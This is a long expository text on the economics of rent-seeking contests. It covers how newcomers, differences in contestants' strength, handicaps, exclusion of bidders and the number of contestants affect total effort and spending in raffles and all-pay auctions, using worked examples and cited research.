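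Suppose Ann values a prize at $100, and Bob values it at either $100 or $10, with equal probability. If Ann knew that Bob's valuation was $10, she would spend about $8.30, and Bob would compete because his first dollar would raise his expected winnings by more than a dollar. But because Bob might value the prize at $100, Ann spends about $11. If Bob's valuation is in fact $10, he stays out, because anything he spent would exceed his expected winnings.

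Uncertainty can also bring weak contestants in. In Gallice (2014), in *Rent-seeking contests with private valuations*, players know their own valuation and the average valuation, v̄, but nothing else about their rivals. Each treats every rival as average and competes only if their own valuation is above

((n − 1)/n)² · v̄

With four players and an average of 16, the threshold is 9. In Gallice's example the valuations are 36, 25, 16 and 9, and the players spend 9, 6, 3 and nothing. If they knew each other's valuations, the player with a valuation of 16 would spend only about 0.6, because two rivals are unusually strong. A fourth player would then need a valuation above 15.4 to compete.

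This rule is an approximation, because a player who follows it treats all rivals as average when some will be stronger and some weaker. Gallice (2017), in *An approximate solution to rent seeking contests with private information*, finds that it performs well for a wide range of cases.

Contests can still have a unique equilibrium when players have private information. *Unique equilibrium in contests with incomplete information* gives general conditions for this, which cover contests where players compete when they turn out to be strong and stay out when they turn out to be weak.

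Contestants may also be unsure of their own costs, for example when developing something new. Wasser (2010), in *Rent-seeking Contests under Symmetric and Asymmetric Information*, finds that total effective effort is lower when nobody knows any of the costs than when everyone knows only their own or everyone knows them all. Suppose two contestants compete for $100, and each has a unit cost of 1 or 3, with equal probability. If neither knows any costs, both act as if their cost were 2, and total effective effort is 25 units. If both know all the costs, it is 50 units when both costs are low, 25 when they differ and about 17 when both are high, for an average of about 29. The average is higher because contestants who know the costs can respond to them, and low costs raise effort by more than high costs reduce it.

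## Calculating what one more contestant changes

When a newcomer competes in a raffle, total effective effort always rises, but total outlay can rise or fall. Outlay can fall because a more productive newcomer spends less on each unit of effective effort than the contestants it displaces.

Suppose two incumbents, each with a unit cost of 1, compete for a $100 prize. Each spends $25, so total outlay is $50 and total effective effort is 50 units. By the participation test, a newcomer with a unit cost of c competes only if c is below 2.

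### Why total effective effort rises

If the newcomer would want a positive share at the old level of total effort, the contestants' shares now add up to more than 100%. Total effort then has to rise until the sum is back to 100%.

In the example, the three costs add up to 2 + c, so

total effective effort = 2V / (2 + c)

Total effort is 50 units when the newcomer's cost, c, is 2, 66.7 when c is 1, and 83.3 when c is 0.4. It approaches 100 as c approaches zero.

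The argument also works when the incumbents differ in strength and when some of them drop out. It requires only that share functions fall as total effort rises, which Cornes and Hartley prove for any contest with constant or diminishing returns to outlay. It therefore covers values of r below 1, provided one raises each effort to the power r before adding them up.

Every incumbent's chance of winning falls, and the weakest incumbents' chances fall the most. A contestant's chance of losing is cᵢ · Y / V, so if total effective effort Y rises by 20%, everyone's chance of losing also rises by 20%. A favourite's chance of winning drops from 90% to 88%, while an outsider's drops from 20% to 4%.

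In other contests, total effort does not always rise with the number of contestants. *Comparative Statics of Contests and Rent-Seeking Games* (Nti, 1997) shows that as the number of equal contestants grows, each spends less, but the total rises only in a certain class of contests. *Robust Comparative Statics in Contests* (Gama and Rietzke, 2017) gives conditions under which total effort falls as equal contestants join. In those contests, unlike in a raffle, the cost of extra effort falls sharply as a contestant does more of it, and there is some chance that nobody wins.

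### Why total outlay depends on concentration

In a raffle, each contestant spends pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ) · V. The winning probabilities add up to 1, so adding up the outlays and dividing by V gives

rent dissipation = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

The sum of squared win probabilities measures how concentrated the outcome is, just as the Herfindahl index does for firms' market shares. It is 1 when one contestant is certain to win, ½ when two have equal chances and ⅓ when three do. A newcomer therefore raises total outlay only if they make the outcome less concentrated. Dissipation is also the probability that two independent draws with these win probabilities would produce different winners.

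The part of the prize that contestants do not spend is their profit. A contestant with probability pᵢ of winning a prize worth V expects a profit of pᵢ² · V. A favourite with an 80% chance of winning a $100 prize therefore expects $64, whereas five equal contestants expect only $4 each.

Cornes and Hartley rewrite the formula for m active contestants as

rent dissipation = (m − 1)/m − [(p₁ − 1/m)² + … + (pₘ − 1/m)²]

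The first term is what m equal contestants would dissipate, and the second is the reduction due to differences between the actual contestants. An extra active contestant always raises the first term, but a strong one can raise the second by more, so that total dissipation falls.

The same relationship holds for other values of r whenever contestants choose fixed outlays, except that dissipation is r times as large for the same winning probabilities.

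### From a weak newcomer to a dominant one

In the example with two incumbents, the newcomer wins with probability (2 − c)/(2 + c) and each incumbent with probability c/(2 + c). Substituting these into the formula gives

rent dissipation = 2c · (4 − c) / (2 + c)²

The table shows the results for a $100 prize.

| Newcomer's unit cost | Newcomer's chance | Newcomer's outlay | Each incumbent's outlay | Total outlay | Total effective effort |
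|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 0% | $0 | $25.00 | $50.00 | 50.0 |
| 1.5 | 14% | $12.24 | $24.49 | $61.22 | 57.1 |
| 1 | 33% | $22.22 | $22.22 | $66.67 | 66.7 |
| 0.5 | 60% | $24.00 | $16.00 | $56.00 | 80.0 |
| 0.4 | 67% | $22.22 | $13.89 | $50.00 | 83.3 |
| 0.1 | 90% | $8.62 | $4.54 | $17.69 | 95.2 |

A weak newcomer adds to total outlay because the incumbents hardly react. When c = 1.5, the newcomer spends about $12 and each incumbent cuts back by only about 50 cents. Total outlay peaks at $66.67 when all three are equally strong. As the newcomer becomes stronger than the incumbents, they cut back faster, and eventually the newcomer also spends less because it has little to gain from spending more.

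At c = 0.4, when the newcomer is 2.5 times as productive as the incumbents, total outlay is back to $50. Three equal contestants would dissipate 66.7% of the prize, but the inequality lowers this by 16.7 percentage points. Although total outlay is the same as in the original contest, each incumbent's expected profit has fallen from $25 to less than $3, while the newcomer expects about $44. If the newcomer is even more productive, total outlay is below $50.

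With more incumbents, a smaller advantage is enough to reduce total outlay. If there are m equal incumbents, the formula implies that total outlay falls when the newcomer's chance of winning is above 2/(m + 1), twice what it would be if everyone were equal. The newcomer's productivity then has to be more than

(m² + 1) / (m · (m − 1))

times that of the incumbents. That is 2.5 times with two incumbents, 1.67 with three, 1.3 with five and 1.12 with ten. A newcomer who is twice as productive as the incumbents raises dissipation from 50% to 56% when there are two of them, but lowers it from 90% to 70% when there are ten. Ten equal contestants already spend nearly the whole prize, so another contestant can't add much, while a dominant one can take away a great deal.

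When the incumbents are unequal, a newcomer who is no stronger than the best of them can reduce total outlay. In the earlier example with costs of 2, 3, 3.5 and 4, the four contestants spend $62.40. The newcomer with a cost of 2 drives out the two weakest and raises effective effort from 24 to 28.6 units, but total outlay falls slightly, to $61.22.

However, a newcomer who is only just strong enough to compete always raises total outlay. The newcomer's chance of winning is so small that its square is negligible, while every incumbent's chance falls, so the sum of the squared chances falls.

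### How incumbents respond

An incumbent with chance p of winning spends p · (1 − p) · V, which is largest when p is one half. A newcomer lowers every incumbent's chance, so an incumbent whose chance was one half or less spends less. A favourite whose chance was above one half spends more, unless the newcomer pushes that chance well below one half.

A leader with a unit cost of 1 and a follower with a unit cost of 2 compete for $100. The leader wins two times in three, and each spends $22.22, for a total of $44.44. If a second follower with a unit cost of 2 joins, the leader's chance of winning falls to 60% and their spending rises to $24. The original follower cuts their spending to $16, the new follower also spends $16, and total spending rises to $56.

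The leader spends more because they now hold a smaller share of the tickets, so buying another ticket reduces the chance that one of their existing tickets wins by less. Their expected profit still falls from about $44 to $36.

If the newcomer were as strong as the leader, the follower would drop out and the two strong contestants would spend $25 each. The leader would spend more than against two followers, but total spending would be only $50. Total spending is therefore higher here with a weaker newcomer than with a stronger one, because winning chances of 60%, 20% and 20% are less concentrated than chances of 50% and 50%.

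Gama and Rietzke prove that this response holds in a broad class of contests, not just the raffle. If a contestant's best effort exceeds the rivals' combined effort, it rises as their combined effort rises. Otherwise it falls. Either change can be zero. In one of their examples, the cost of extra effort jumps once a contestant has supplied one unit, so each contestant supplies exactly one unit whether there are two contestants or ten.

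All of this assumes that everyone chooses their outlay at the same time. If the two equal incumbents commit first and an equally strong newcomer sees what they have spent, the incumbents spend about $28 each, up from $25 without a newcomer, because a large outlay discourages the newcomer from spending. The newcomer spends about $19, and the total is $75, compared with $66.67 when all three choose at once.

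*Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) shows that adding contestants at any stage of such contests still raises total effort, but the order of moves can matter more than the number of contestants. Three equal contestants who move one after another, each seeing the earlier outlays, together spend 78.9% of the prize, while four who move at the same time spend 75%. Letting contestants see more of one another's outlays before they choose their own always raises the total.

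The concentration formula doesn't apply to these sequential contests. When the newcomer moves last, the winning chances are 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%. The formula would put dissipation at about 66%, but it is actually 75%. Anyone using winning chances to estimate spending therefore needs to know whether some contestants committed before others.

### When contestants value the prize differently

Matros (2006), in *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations*, proves that adding a player increases rent dissipation in contests where a dollar buys everyone the same amount of effort but some players value the prize more than others. This is compatible with the finding that a strong newcomer can reduce total outlay, because the newcomer's strength has a different source in that case.

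Write Vᵢ for contestant i's valuation and X for total outlay. In a raffle, the best outlay gives

pᵢ = 1 − X / Vᵢ

This is the share function again, with total outlay in place of total effective effort. By the same argument as before, an active newcomer makes the shares add up to more than 100%, so X must rise. With m active contestants,

X = (m − 1) / (1/V₁ + 1/V₂ + … + 1/Vₘ)

Suppose the two incumbents value the prize at $100 and the newcomer values it at $250. This newcomer has the same chance of winning, 67%, as one who values the prize at $100 and has a unit cost of 0.4. Each incumbent spends $13.89 in both cases. Both newcomers exert 55.6 units of effort, for which the low-cost newcomer pays $22.22 and the high-valuation newcomer pays $55.56. Total outlay is therefore $50 with the low-cost newcomer and $83.33 with the high-valuation newcomer.

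An analyst who observed only the winning probabilities could not tell these cases apart. To predict whether a strong newcomer raises total spending, the analyst would need to know whether the newcomer has better technology or more to gain from winning. If the newcomer has both advantages, total spending could rise or fall.

The increase that Matros found is also an increase in dollars. The share of the prize's value that is spent is harder to define when contestants value the prize differently. Without the newcomer, the two incumbents spend a total of $50 on a prize worth $100 to each of them. With the newcomer, who values the prize at $250 and usually wins, the prize is worth $200 to the winner on average. Total spending rises from $50 to $83.33, but falls from 50% to about 42% of the prize's average value to the winner.

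Matros also found that when someone joins, each existing player's chance of winning falls, while an individual player's spending can rise or fall. Both results fit the calculation above. Each existing player now spends (1 − pᵢ) · pᵢ · Vᵢ, so a favourite whose chance of winning is above one half again has a reason to spend more when a weaker rival joins.

### Why barring the strongest bidder can raise spending

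In an all-pay auction, a strong newcomer can reduce total spending even when they are strong because they value the prize more. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) showed in *Rigging the lobbying process* that a politician who wants to collect as much as possible from lobbyists may therefore do best to exclude those who value the prize most, a result called the exclusion principle. They treated lobbying as an all-pay auction because politicians cannot openly sell favours, and refunding the losers' campaign contributions would make it obvious that they were doing so.

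If the three highest valuations are v₁ > v₂ > v₃, only the top two bidders compete, and their expected total spending is

(v₁ + v₂) · v₂ / (2v₁)

Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, explain that if one bidder values the prize far more than the others, removing that bidder can make the others compete harder. In the previous example, the two $100 bidders spend an average of $50 each without the $250 bidder. If the $250 bidder joins, expected total spending falls from $100 to between about $68 and $70, depending on which equilibrium they play. Baye and colleagues characterised these equilibria in 1996.

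When only one of the two $100 bidders competes with the $250 newcomer, average total spending is $70. The newcomer never needs to bid more than $100 and spends $50 on average, no more than either original bidder did. The $100 bidder who still competes bids nothing 60% of the time and spends only $20 on average. The newcomer's spending replaces that of the bidder who stays out, and the other bidder spends less than before, so excluding the newcomer would raise the total from $70 to $100.

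Excluding the strongest bidder raises expected spending only if the two strongest remaining bidders have fairly similar valuations. With valuations of $100, $80 and $60, expected spending is $72, but excluding the $100 bidder reduces it to $52.50. The formula implies that exclusion cannot raise expected spending if the third-highest valuation is less than about 62% of the second-highest, however strong the top bidder is.

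Fang (2002) shows in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying* that the exclusion principle fails in a lottery. If an active contestant is removed, the remaining contestants' shares add up to less than 100% at the old total, so total spending has to fall. With valuations of $100, $100 and $250, excluding the strongest contestant cuts total spending from $83.33 to $50. The other two spend less when the strongest contestant is present, $13.89 each instead of $25, but that contestant's $55.56 more than offsets the reduction.

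The two contests differ because a small bid gains much less in an all-pay auction than in a raffle. A weak bidder who spends $5 against a strong bidder in the auction will almost certainly lose, whereas $5 spent on raffle tickets always buys some chance of winning. A strong bidder in the auction can also guarantee a win by bidding slightly more than the second-highest valuation, and so has no reason to bid higher, while a strong contestant in a raffle can always improve their chance by spending more.

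Mealem and Nitzan, in *Contest effort*, describe Fang's comparison in similar terms, noting that spending in a raffle depends less on the gap between contestants than spending in an auction does. With two contestants, total spending in the raffle is v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂), which exceeds spending in the auction once the higher valuation is more than about 2.41 times the lower. With valuations of $250 and $100, total spending is $71.43 in the raffle and $70 in the auction.

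The source of the newcomer's strength also matters in the auction. If all three bidders value the prize at $100 and the newcomer is 2.5 times as productive as the others, total effective effort falls from 100 units to between 68 and 70, and total outlay falls from $100 to $40. In a raffle, the same newcomer would raise effective effort from 50 to 83.3 units and leave outlay unchanged. The claim that an active newcomer raises effective effort therefore does not hold in contests where the highest effort always wins.

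The exclusion principle also assumes that the politician has no better way to deal with a dominant bidder. Gale and Stegeman consider a rule under which the strongest bidder wins only by beating every other bid by a set margin; otherwise, the highest of the other bidders wins. The strongest bidder responds by adding the margin to their usual bid, which leaves everyone's chance of winning unchanged. With one $250 bidder and one $100 bidder, a margin of just under $150 would raise expected spending from $70 to almost $220, far more than the $100 available from two equal bidders. Under this rule, the politician never gains by excluding the strongest bidder, but may still gain by excluding others.

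A handicap works in a similar way. If the politician counted each dollar from the $250 bidder as 40 cents, that bidder and a $100 bidder would compete as equals. Mealem and Nitzan report that the best handicap raises expected spending to the average of the two valuations, here $175. *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Contests* finds that the exclusion principle no longer applies when the organiser can bias an all-pay auction this way. These rules are useful only if the politician applies them openly enough for bidders to respond, but treating lobbyists differently may attract the attention the politician wanted to avoid.

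Excluding the right bidder also requires a lot of information. *A note on the Exclusion Principle* considers a seller who does not know the bidders' valuations, although the bidders know one another's. If the seller regards the valuations as independent draws from the same distribution, and that distribution has a monotonic hazard rate (a common regularity condition), reducing the number of bidders does not benefit the seller. *Financial Constraints and Multivariate Incomplete Information in the Mixture Model of Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2023) studies a model where performance is partly random and contestants have private information, and finds that the principle can even reverse when contestants differ.

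Politicians may shorten a list of applicants for other reasons. Gale and Stegeman suggest that a quick first screening could save the politician time and spare applicants the cost of preparing full proposals. A short list is therefore weak evidence that a politician is trying to make the remaining lobbyists spend more.

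## Judging the effect of closing the gap between contestants

Competition can also increase when a follower becomes more productive, even if the pool of potential contestants stays the same. In a raffle between two contestants, this raises total outlay until the follower is as productive as the leader. With more contestants, it can lower total outlay, because the improvement may drive others out.

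### The discouragement effect

If two contestants have productivities a and b, they win a raffle with probabilities a/(a + b) and b/(a + b). Each spends the product of these two probabilities times V, so

rent dissipation = 2ab / (a + b)²

| Follower's productivity, as a share of the leader's | Leader's chance | Total outlay, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 56% | 49.4% |
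| 50% | 67% | 44.4% |
| 25% | 80% | 32% |
| 10% | 91% | 16.5% |

In the usual account of the discouragement effect, the weaker contestant gains little from extra effort and cuts back, which lets the stronger one relax. Many policies aim to narrow gaps in ability between contestants. *Heterogeneity, Leveling the Playing Field, and Affirmative Action in Contests* (Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee, 2020) lists low effort, inequality and a lack of diversity among the problems that unequal abilities often cause.

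Closing the gap raises dissipation much more when the gap is wide. A follower who improves from 10% to 25% of the leader's productivity adds 15.5 percentage points to dissipation, but one who improves from 80% to 100% adds only 0.6. The effect is weaker in less decisive contests. With r = ½, dissipation is 24.3% when the follower has half the leader's productivity and 25% when the two are equally productive.

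### Levelling and general improvement

When a follower improves and the leader gets no worse, the contestants become more equal and also more productive on average. The table shows the two changes separately for a $100 prize.

| Unit costs | Total effective effort | Total outlay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 33.3 units | $44.44 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 33.3 units | $50.00 |
| 1 and 1 | 50 units | $50.00 |

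Moving from the first row to the second is pure levelling, because the average cost stays at 1.5. Outlay rises but effective effort does not. Moving from the second row to the third is a general improvement, which raises effective effort by half and leaves outlay unchanged. When the follower's cost falls from 2 to 1, the contest moves straight from the first row to the third, so all of the extra outlay comes from the levelling and all of the extra effective effort comes from the lower average cost.

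The same separation works for any number of contestants, as long as the same ones stay active. By the earlier formula, the total effective effort of m active contestants depends only on their average unit cost, c̄. Dissipation depends on how widely their costs vary around that average:

rent dissipation = (m − 1)/m · [1 − (m − 1) · (s/c̄)²]

where s is the standard deviation of their costs. A policy that narrows the spread without changing the average therefore raises outlay and leaves effective effort alone.

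### When a follower's improvement lowers total outlay

Suppose a leader with a unit cost of 1 competes for $100 against ten followers who each have a unit cost of 2. The leader wins 52% of the time and each follower about 5%. The leader spends about $25 and each follower about $4.50, for a total of $70.29. The table shows what happens as one follower's unit cost falls and the other nine stay at 2.

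| Improving follower's cost | Their chance | Chance of each other follower | Total outlay | Total effective effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8% | 4.8% | $70.29 | 47.6 |
| 1.75 | 15.7% | 3.6% | $69.53 | 48.2 |
| 1.5 | 26.8% | 2.4% | $66.03 | 48.8 |
| 1.25 | 38.3% | 1.2% | $59.59 | 49.4 |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | $50.00 | 50.0 |

When the improving follower matches the leader, the other nine drop out. The improving follower spends about $20 more, but the nine who left had been spending about $41 in total. Effective effort still rises slightly, because the two remaining contestants get twice as much effort per dollar as the nine did.

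One follower has caught up with the leader, leaving the other nine behind, and the outcome has become more concentrated. If all ten followers had caught up, total outlay would have risen to about $91.

The share functions imply that a small improvement by one contestant lowers total outlay if that contestant's chance of winning is already above a weighted average of the rivals' chances, with each rival weighted by their chance of losing. With two contestants, the follower therefore has to overtake the leader before further improvement lowers outlay. With ten followers, the average is about 7%, and the improving follower passes it when their cost has fallen from 2 to about 1.95.

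As with a strong newcomer, strengthening a follower lowers total outlay only if the added strength comes from productivity. Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013), in *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*, report Stein's finding that total outlay increases with each contestant's valuation of the prize. If the leader valued the prize at $100 and ten equally productive followers each valued it at $50, all eleven together would spend $47.60. Raising one follower's valuation to $100 would again drive out the other nine, but total outlay would rise to $50.

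### Whether the discouragement effect is general

Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, argue that the discouragement effect has no robust theoretical basis in static contests, where everyone chooses their effort once and at the same time. They classify contest models by whether total effort changes when equal contestants all become stronger by the same amount. If it stays the same, the model has relative types, meaning that only differences in strength matter. If it changes, the model has absolute types.

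Total outlay in the two-contestant raffle is an example of relative types because a general improvement leaves it unchanged, while total effective effort rises and so is an example of absolute types. Drugov and Ryvkin list these as two separate models, but both models describe the same raffle with effort measured in different units.

With absolute types, the effect of levelling depends on which average is held constant, so the claim that inequality reduces effort is incomplete unless it specifies that average. In the earlier example, with costs of 1 and 2 (productivities of 1 and 0.5), effective effort is 33.3 units. Giving both contestants the average cost, 1.5, leaves effort unchanged. Giving both the average productivity, 0.75, raises it to 37.5 units. Giving both the root mean square of the two costs, about 1.58, lowers it to 31.6 units. Drugov and Ryvkin prove that in every model with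 absolute types whose total effort depends on one of the common kinds of average, levelling raises effort if one average is held constant and lowers it if another is.

Relative types avoid this ambiguity, but they don't guarantee discouragement. In one of Drugov and Ryvkin's examples, a contestant's chance depends on the difference between two efforts, and an advantage makes one's own effort more powerful and the rival's less powerful:

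p₁ = ½ + t · e₁ − e₂/t

Here e₁ and e₂ are the efforts and t is the first contestant's strength relative to the second's. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and an effort of e costs 2e². Equal contestants each exert 0.25 units. If the first is 25% stronger, they exert 0.31 and 0.20 units, so the total rises from 0.50 to about 0.51. This example uses a higher cost of effort than Drugov and Ryvkin do, because at theirs the weaker contestant would do better to drop out. It shows that inequality does not necessarily reduce total effort, though few real contests are likely to follow this formula.

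Even where a wider gap between contestants lowers total effort, the usual claim that both try less hard is often wrong. In most of the models that Drugov and Ryvkin examine, a wider gap makes one contestant try harder and the other less hard. They know of only one widely used model, the two-contestant raffle and its equivalents, in which both always reduce their effort. The discouragement effect on total effort therefore holds in that raffle, but it may not hold in a contest with different rules.

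The effect also depends on the cost of effort. Ryvkin (2013), in *Heterogeneity of Players and Aggregate Effort in Contests*, studies contests between nearly equal players in which each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. A wider spread of abilities around the same average raises total effort if costs are not too steep and lowers it if they are steep enough. Ryvkin uses a second-order approximation around the point where all players are equal, because earlier linear approximations showed no effect of inequality.

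A rising cost per unit of effort can have this effect. For example, two contestants compete for $100 in a raffle, and an effort of e costs each of them c · e². If c is 1 for both, each exerts 3.54 units. If c is 0.5 for one and 1.5 for the other, they exert 4.82 and 2.78 units. Total effort rises from 7.07 to 7.60 units, but total outlay falls from $25 to about $23. With a constant cost per unit, the same change would have left total effort unchanged.

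Tullock's rule also discourages the contestant with less effective effort, because when the leader adds effort, each extra unit from the other contestant raises their chance of winning by less. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, call this suppression and show that it holds for every value of r. They also study a rule that allows the opposite effect, which they call empowerment. In a patent race with strong patents, more research by the leading firm leaves less for the other to gain. If knowledge spreads through imitation, reverse engineering and staff moves, the same research can make the trailing firm's work more productive. A Tullock model of such an industry may therefore exaggerate how much a leader discourages its rivals. However, empowerment does not necessarily increase total effort, since Sorokin and Matros find that expected effort is highest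 under moderate suppression when both firms know each other's costs.

In contests with several rounds, a gap can open between contestants who started as equals. Suppose two equal contestants play a series of raffles, and the first to win two gets $100. If the winner of the first round also wins the second, they get $100; if they lose it, the contestants are even again, a position worth $25 to each after spending. The second round is therefore worth $75 to the leader but only $25 to the other contestant, who gets nothing by losing. They spend about $14 and $5 in that round, compared with $25 each in a deciding third round, if there is one.

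The contestants' expected spending over the whole series is about $64, well short of the full prize but more than the $50 they would spend in a single raffle. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) attributes the discouragement in such contests to the lasting effect of early wins, and finds that contestants can spend almost as much as the prize is worth when dominance is only temporary.

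Drugov and Ryvkin object to assuming that a fairer contest guarantees higher effort, but they do not conclude that levelling policies are a mistake. Levelling may still raise effort if a contest resembles the model that predicts discouragement, or people may lose heart for psychological reasons that these models ignore. Field studies of dominant athletes have found effects in both directions.

### Handicaps that maximise effort

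An organiser who wants more effort can change the rules instead of the contestants. Franke and colleagues consider a raffle in which the organiser multiplies each contestant's effort by a weight before calculating the chances of winning. If a contestant's weight is 2, each of that contestant's tickets counts twice. They look for the weights that produce the most total effort, measured before weighting.

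Contestant i's chance of winning under the best weights, when k contestants are active, is

pᵢ = ½ · [1 − (k − 2) · cᵢ / (c₁ + … + cₖ)]

In the earlier example with costs of 2, 3, 3.5 and 4 and a $100 prize, the results are as follows.

| Unit cost | Best weight | Chance without weights | Chance with best weights | Effort without weights | Effort with best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 52% | 34% | 12.5 | 11.2 |
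| 3 | 1.34 | 28% | 26% | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| 3.5 | 1.48 | 16% | 22% | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 1.61 | 4% | 18% | 1.0 | 3.7 |

Total effort rises from 24 to 26.2 units. The weights favour the weaker contestants but do not make the contest even. A weight of 2 for the weakest contestant, with matching weights for the others, would give everyone a 25% chance of winning, but total effort would be only 25.7 units. This is because a given chance of winning produces more effort from contestants with lower effort costs.

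To maximise total outlay, an organiser would make the contest completely even, which here would raise outlay to $75. The weights that maximise effort produce an outlay of $73.60, compared with $62.40 without weights. If the contestants differed in how much they valued the prize instead of in their costs, outlay would equal effort, so the effort-maximising weights would also maximise outlay.

With only two contestants, the weights that maximise total effort remove the whole gap. If their costs are 1 and 2, each unit of effort from the higher-cost contestant counts double, both have an even chance of winning, and total effort rises from 33.3 to 37.5 units. Franke and colleagues show that this is a special case. When three or more contestants are available, the weights that maximise effort always keep at least three of them active.

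Fu and Wu (2020) explain in *On the optimal design of biased contests* why a third contestant helps. A contestant's spending depends on p · (1 − p), where p is the contestant's chance of winning, and this product hardly changes when p is close to one half. Suppose two contestants have even chances and the organiser moves one percentage point from one of them to a third. For the contestant who loses the point, p · (1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.2499. For the third contestant, it rises from zero to 0.0099. The organiser gains even if the third contestant's effort costs 20 times as much. By similar reasoning, the best rule never gives anyone more than a 50% chance. A contestant with a 60% chance would exert the same effort with a 40% chance, and the organiser could use the other 20 points to motivate somebody else.

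The best rule may still leave out the weakest contestants. Franke, Leininger and Wasser (2016), in *Optimal Favoritism in All-Pay Auctions and Lottery Contests*, give the test. With contestants in order of cost, contestant k is active if

(k − 2) · cₖ < c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ

The ordinary participation test has k − 1 in place of k − 2, so the best weights never reduce the number of active contestants and often increase it. In one example from the 2009 paper, seven contestants have costs from 1 to 7. Only the two strongest would compete in an ordinary raffle. Under the best weights, four compete, with chances of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and total effort for a $100 prize rises from 33.3 to 42.1 units. Including the fifth contestant would reduce the others' chances too much for the effort that contestant would add.

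An organiser who could apply the weights would also keep the weaker followers in the ten-follower example. Under the ordinary rule, nine followers drop out after the tenth catches up with the leader. The best weighted rule gives each of the nine a 5% chance of winning and each of the two strong contestants 27.5%. Total effort is then 61.3 units instead of 50, and total outlay is about $83 instead of $50.

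A head start, meaning free tickets, usually works less well than a weight, because the recipient can buy fewer tickets and have the same chance. Franke, Leininger and Wasser find that a raffle organiser who can use only head starts should use them only when one contestant is far ahead. If two contestants value the prize at $400 and $100, they spend $80 in total in an ordinary raffle. Giving the weaker one 100 free tickets makes that contestant stop spending, but the stronger one then spends $100. The best weights would raise the total to $125. In an all-pay auction, however, head starts raise more than weights do. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, also find that when two players compete on several dimensions at once, the best rule may include a head start for the weaker one.

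The case for favouring weak contestants is less secure outside the standard raffle. Fu and Wu allow for diminishing returns to effort and find that, with three or more contestants, the best weights can favour a stronger contestant over a weaker one, or favour the middle-ranked contestant most. The weakest contestants are still the first to be excluded.

The best rule also depends on the organiser's aim. Fu and Wu show that if only the winner's effort is useful, as when a firm loses the candidates it doesn't promote, the best rule keeps only the two strongest contestants and lets the stronger one win more often. In a raffle with costs of 1 and 2, the stronger contestant should win about 58% of the time, compared with 67% under the ordinary rule and 50% under the rule that maximises total effort.

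## Accounting for large numbers and the cost of entry

Differences in strength between contestants often lower total effort when there are only a few of them. With many contestants this effect usually disappears, but not when a single leader faces many weaker rivals. The number of contestants depends on the cost of entry, which also uses up part of the prize's value.

### Many equal contestants

In a raffle between n equals, dissipation is (n − 1)/n, which approaches 100% as n grows. Cornes and Hartley extend this to any contest with constant or diminishing returns to outlay. Their answer depends on an elasticity, the percentage by which effective effort rises when a contestant's outlay rises by 1%:

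rent dissipation = (1 − 1/n) · elasticity

Since total outlay cannot exceed the prize, each contestant's outlay shrinks towards zero as n grows. Dissipation therefore approaches the elasticity of effort with respect to outlay at very small outlays. If the first dollar has a finite return, effort is nearly proportional to outlay when outlays are tiny, so the elasticity is 1 and contestants spend almost the whole prize. Under Tullock's rule with r below 1, the elasticity is r at every outlay, so with r = ½ at least half the prize remains unspent no matter how many people compete.

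This second result again depends on the unlimited return to the first dollar. The table shows what happens, with r = ½ and a $100 prize, if the formula includes a small constant ($1) that makes that return finite.

| Contestants | Dissipation under Tullock's rule | Dissipation with the $1 constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 31.1% |
| 10 | 45% | 61.8% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 85.8% |
| 1,000 | 49.95% | 97.6% |

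Two contestants spend about $16 each with the constant, which makes little difference at that level. A thousand contestants spend about 10 cents each, and the constant then almost doubles the total. Cornes and Hartley note that growth theory often uses a similar assumption of unlimited first returns, but there it keeps solutions away from zero. In a large contest, everyone's spending is close to zero, where the assumption is least plausible. A claim that diminishing returns will leave much of the prize unspent in a very large contest therefore needs evidence about very small outlays.

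Even in the raffle, 20 equal contestants are needed for total effort to reach 95% of the prize, and 100 for it to reach 99%. *Optimal Sequential Contests* describes such numbers as unrealistically large and shows that far fewer contestants are enough if they move one after another. By its method, five contestants who each see the earlier outlays spend about 96% of the prize, roughly as much as 24 who move simultaneously.

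These limits do not apply when r is above 1, because only a few contestants can then be active, however many would like to compete.

### Several types of contestant

Suppose there are several types of contestant, and the first dollar spent has a finite return for all of them. As in the raffle, if there are enough contestants of the type with the highest return on that dollar, the other types spend nothing. Dissipation then approaches 100% as more contestants of the highest-return type join, as it does when all contestants are identical.

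If returns to the first dollar are unlimited, nobody drops out, but one type still dominates. Suppose half the contestants have r = ½ and the other half have r = 0.8. With outlays measured in dollars, one cent buys the first type 0.1 units of effort and the second only 0.025, while $100 buys the first type 10 units and the second about 40. In a large contest everyone's outlay is small, so the contestants with r = ½ supply almost all the effort. Cornes and Hartley prove that dissipation then approaches the lowest elasticity among the types, here 50%, as long as that type remains more than a negligible fraction of the contestants.

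### One leader and many followers

The result for finite first returns holds only if there are many contestants of the best type. Cornes and Hartley give a counterexample in which one leader competes in a raffle against a growing number of equal followers.

Let q be the followers' productivity as a share of the leader's. As more followers join, total effective effort rises towards qV, the level at which a follower's first unit of effort only just pays for itself. At that level the leader wins with probability 1 − q and spends q(1 − q)V. The followers win the rest of the time, with a combined probability of q. Each follower's profit is close to zero, so together they spend about as much as they expect to win, which is qV. Adding the two amounts gives

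limit of rent dissipation = q(2 − q)

| Followers' productivity, as a share of the leader's | Leader's chance against very many followers | Dissipation with one follower | Dissipation with very many followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 49.9% | 99% |
| 75% | 25% | 49% | 93.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 44.4% | 75% |
| 25% | 75% | 32% | 43.8% |
| 10% | 90% | 16.5% | 19% |

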